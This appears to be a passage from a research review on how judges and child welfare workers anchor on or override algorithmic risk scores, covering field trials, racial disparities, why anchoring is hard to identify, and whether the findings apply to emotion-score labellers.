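Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the court studies that risk tools have had modest effects at most, and that there is no sign of judges relying on them too much. The first conclusion fits the evidence well, but the second is less secure, because judges can override a tool often and still anchor on its recommendations. For example, a judge who would have set bail at $500 might settle on $2,000 after seeing a recommendation of $5,000. That judge has overridden the tool but still moved a third of the way towards the recommended amount.

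### Child welfare workers

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect decide which families to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that uses past records to estimate the risk to the children. A high enough score makes an investigation the default, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against it.

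A technical fault then caused some of the scores' inputs to come back as zero, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated what the scores should have been. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

This is some of the best evidence that professionals can discount a tool selectively. The workers could do so because they had heard the call and could look up the same records the tool used. Vicente and Matute's diagnosis experiments showed that being able to check isn't always enough. The workers may have been more careful because the consequences were real. However, most of the scoring errors were small, and they weren't errors against a racial group.

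De-Arteaga and colleagues also compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, and found no significant change in racial disparities. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, concluded that workers had reduced the racial disparity that the tool alone would have produced. This was also the main result of their original paper, and it held when they repeated the analysis with corrected data from the county.

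Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers discussed each report of possible abuse or neglect. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would end up in foster care. The trial covered 4,681 children. Workers consulted the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

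Access to the score seems to have helped children. Those whose cases came with a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries afterwards, although this result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068). A combined index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment also improved (p = 0.046).

The workers were about as likely to investigate children with high scores as children with low ones, and seeing the score hardly changed this. The law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the family's history, and many high-scoring families had been investigated recently. Grimon and Mills infer from the teams' written notes that the score saved workers effort in summarising a family's past, which let them focus more on the current allegation.

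The racial result is large but may not be robust. Without the score, workers investigated Black children with below-average risk at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children with similar scores. With the score, the rates were about the same. Anchoring may therefore have narrowed the gap here. Grimon and Mills similarly suggest that a low score prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

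But only 170 of the children were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Workers investigate a whole household at once, and a typical report named two children, so 23 children might represent only about a dozen separate decisions. The score's large effect on this group is also odd, because it barely changed the overall relationship between scores and investigations. Across all Black children, the score lowered investigations by 13 points, with a wide margin of error.

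The tool may also have narrowed health disparities, but the effect was not statistically significant. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills traced to an error in how they used their statistical software.

### Why anchoring is hard to identify in field data

Records from real work normally contain the tool's score and the final decision, but not what the person would have decided alone. Without that information, very different situations look the same in the records.

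Suppose a tool has a 10-point gap between two groups, and the final decisions have a 4-point gap. Any of these invented explanations would fit:

| What happened | Reviewers' own gap | Anchor weight | Final gap | Gap if the score were hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair reviewers absorbed some of the tool's bias | 0 | 0.4 | 4 | 0 |
| Biased reviewers ignored the tool | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Reviewers biased the other way mostly followed the tool | −5 | 0.6 | 4 | −5 |

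Hiding the score would solve the problem in the first case, do nothing in the second and reverse the gap in the third. Stapleton and colleagues' finding is ambiguous in this way. Workers made less unequal decisions than the tool would have, possibly because they corrected it. But workers who would have been fair on their own but adopted 40% of the tool's bias would also have a smaller gap than the tool. The before-and-after comparison by De-Arteaga and colleagues makes a large harmful effect less likely but can't exclude a modest one.

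High agreement is also hard to interpret. The Dane County judge's decisions matched the recommendation 70% of the time, but the judge would have made many of the same decisions without it. Only the odd-numbered cases, in which the judge had no assessment, can show how many.

Professionals often override a tool because they have information it lacks, such as what the caller said or how a defendant behaved in court. If that information differs between groups, a gap in overrides could reflect bias, good judgement or both. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. These judges were less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with addresses in another state, which did little to predict whether they would miss court or reoffend. An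 average over all 62 judges would hide this difference between the two groups.

The mix of cases can also change. Kentucky's 2011 law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. If Albright had left these offences in the data, the cases after the reform would have been more serious on average, and judges would have seemed harsher than they were. Albright excluded them, but the law also required judges to consider the risk ratings, which some had previously ignored.

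To separate the two effects, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the rating changes but the recommendation doesn't. Crossing it changed the rate of bail without money by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points after. If all judges respond to ratings in the same way, they were already using them in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9). Allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation itself raised the rate of bail without money by 4.6 to 6.2 points for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off, where the baseline was 16%. The study estimates the effect of the recommendation, but doesn't establish whether judges anchored on it, trusted it or wanted protection from blame.

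Randomised trials avoid the problem of changing caseloads because both groups of cases come from the same period. They still measure the total effect of having a score, which in Colorado may have come mostly from better discussions. They can also miss bias that people learn from the score. If the same people handle cases with and without it, they may carry that bias over, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did, and the two groups of cases will look more alike than they should. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses data from Dane County to simulate how such design choices can alter a trial's estimate of a tool's effect on judges.

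Varying the score at random would reveal the anchor weight, and the fault in Allegheny County came close to doing this. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a small study in which twelve education experts rated 12 teaching videos on their own, then saw an AI's scores and could revise their ratings. The researchers had secretly moved some of the scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. It would be unethical to give a judge false risk scores in a real case, but a court could ask the judge for a provisional decision before showing the true score.

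### Emotion scores and fairness disclosures at work

None of these field studies involved emotion recognition, and none tested a fairness disclosure. The closest thing to a disclosure was the training in Colorado. Before the trial, workers went through examples of cases where the score would be misleading, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse in a family with no history. Supervisors could still explain the tool's limits when the trial ended. But the same trained workers handled the cases with and without scores, so the trial can't show whether the training made a difference. The training also covered the tool's general limits, not how its errors differed by race.

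The child welfare results may therefore not apply to emotion scores. Those workers had a detailed allegation, the family's records and, in Colorado, several colleagues to argue with. A recruiter watching a recorded interview also has the applicant's answers as some independent evidence. A labeller usually has one photograph, a few seconds and no record to check it against. Labellers are professionals only in that they are paid, and they work in conditions much closer to the laboratory experiments than to the child welfare teams.
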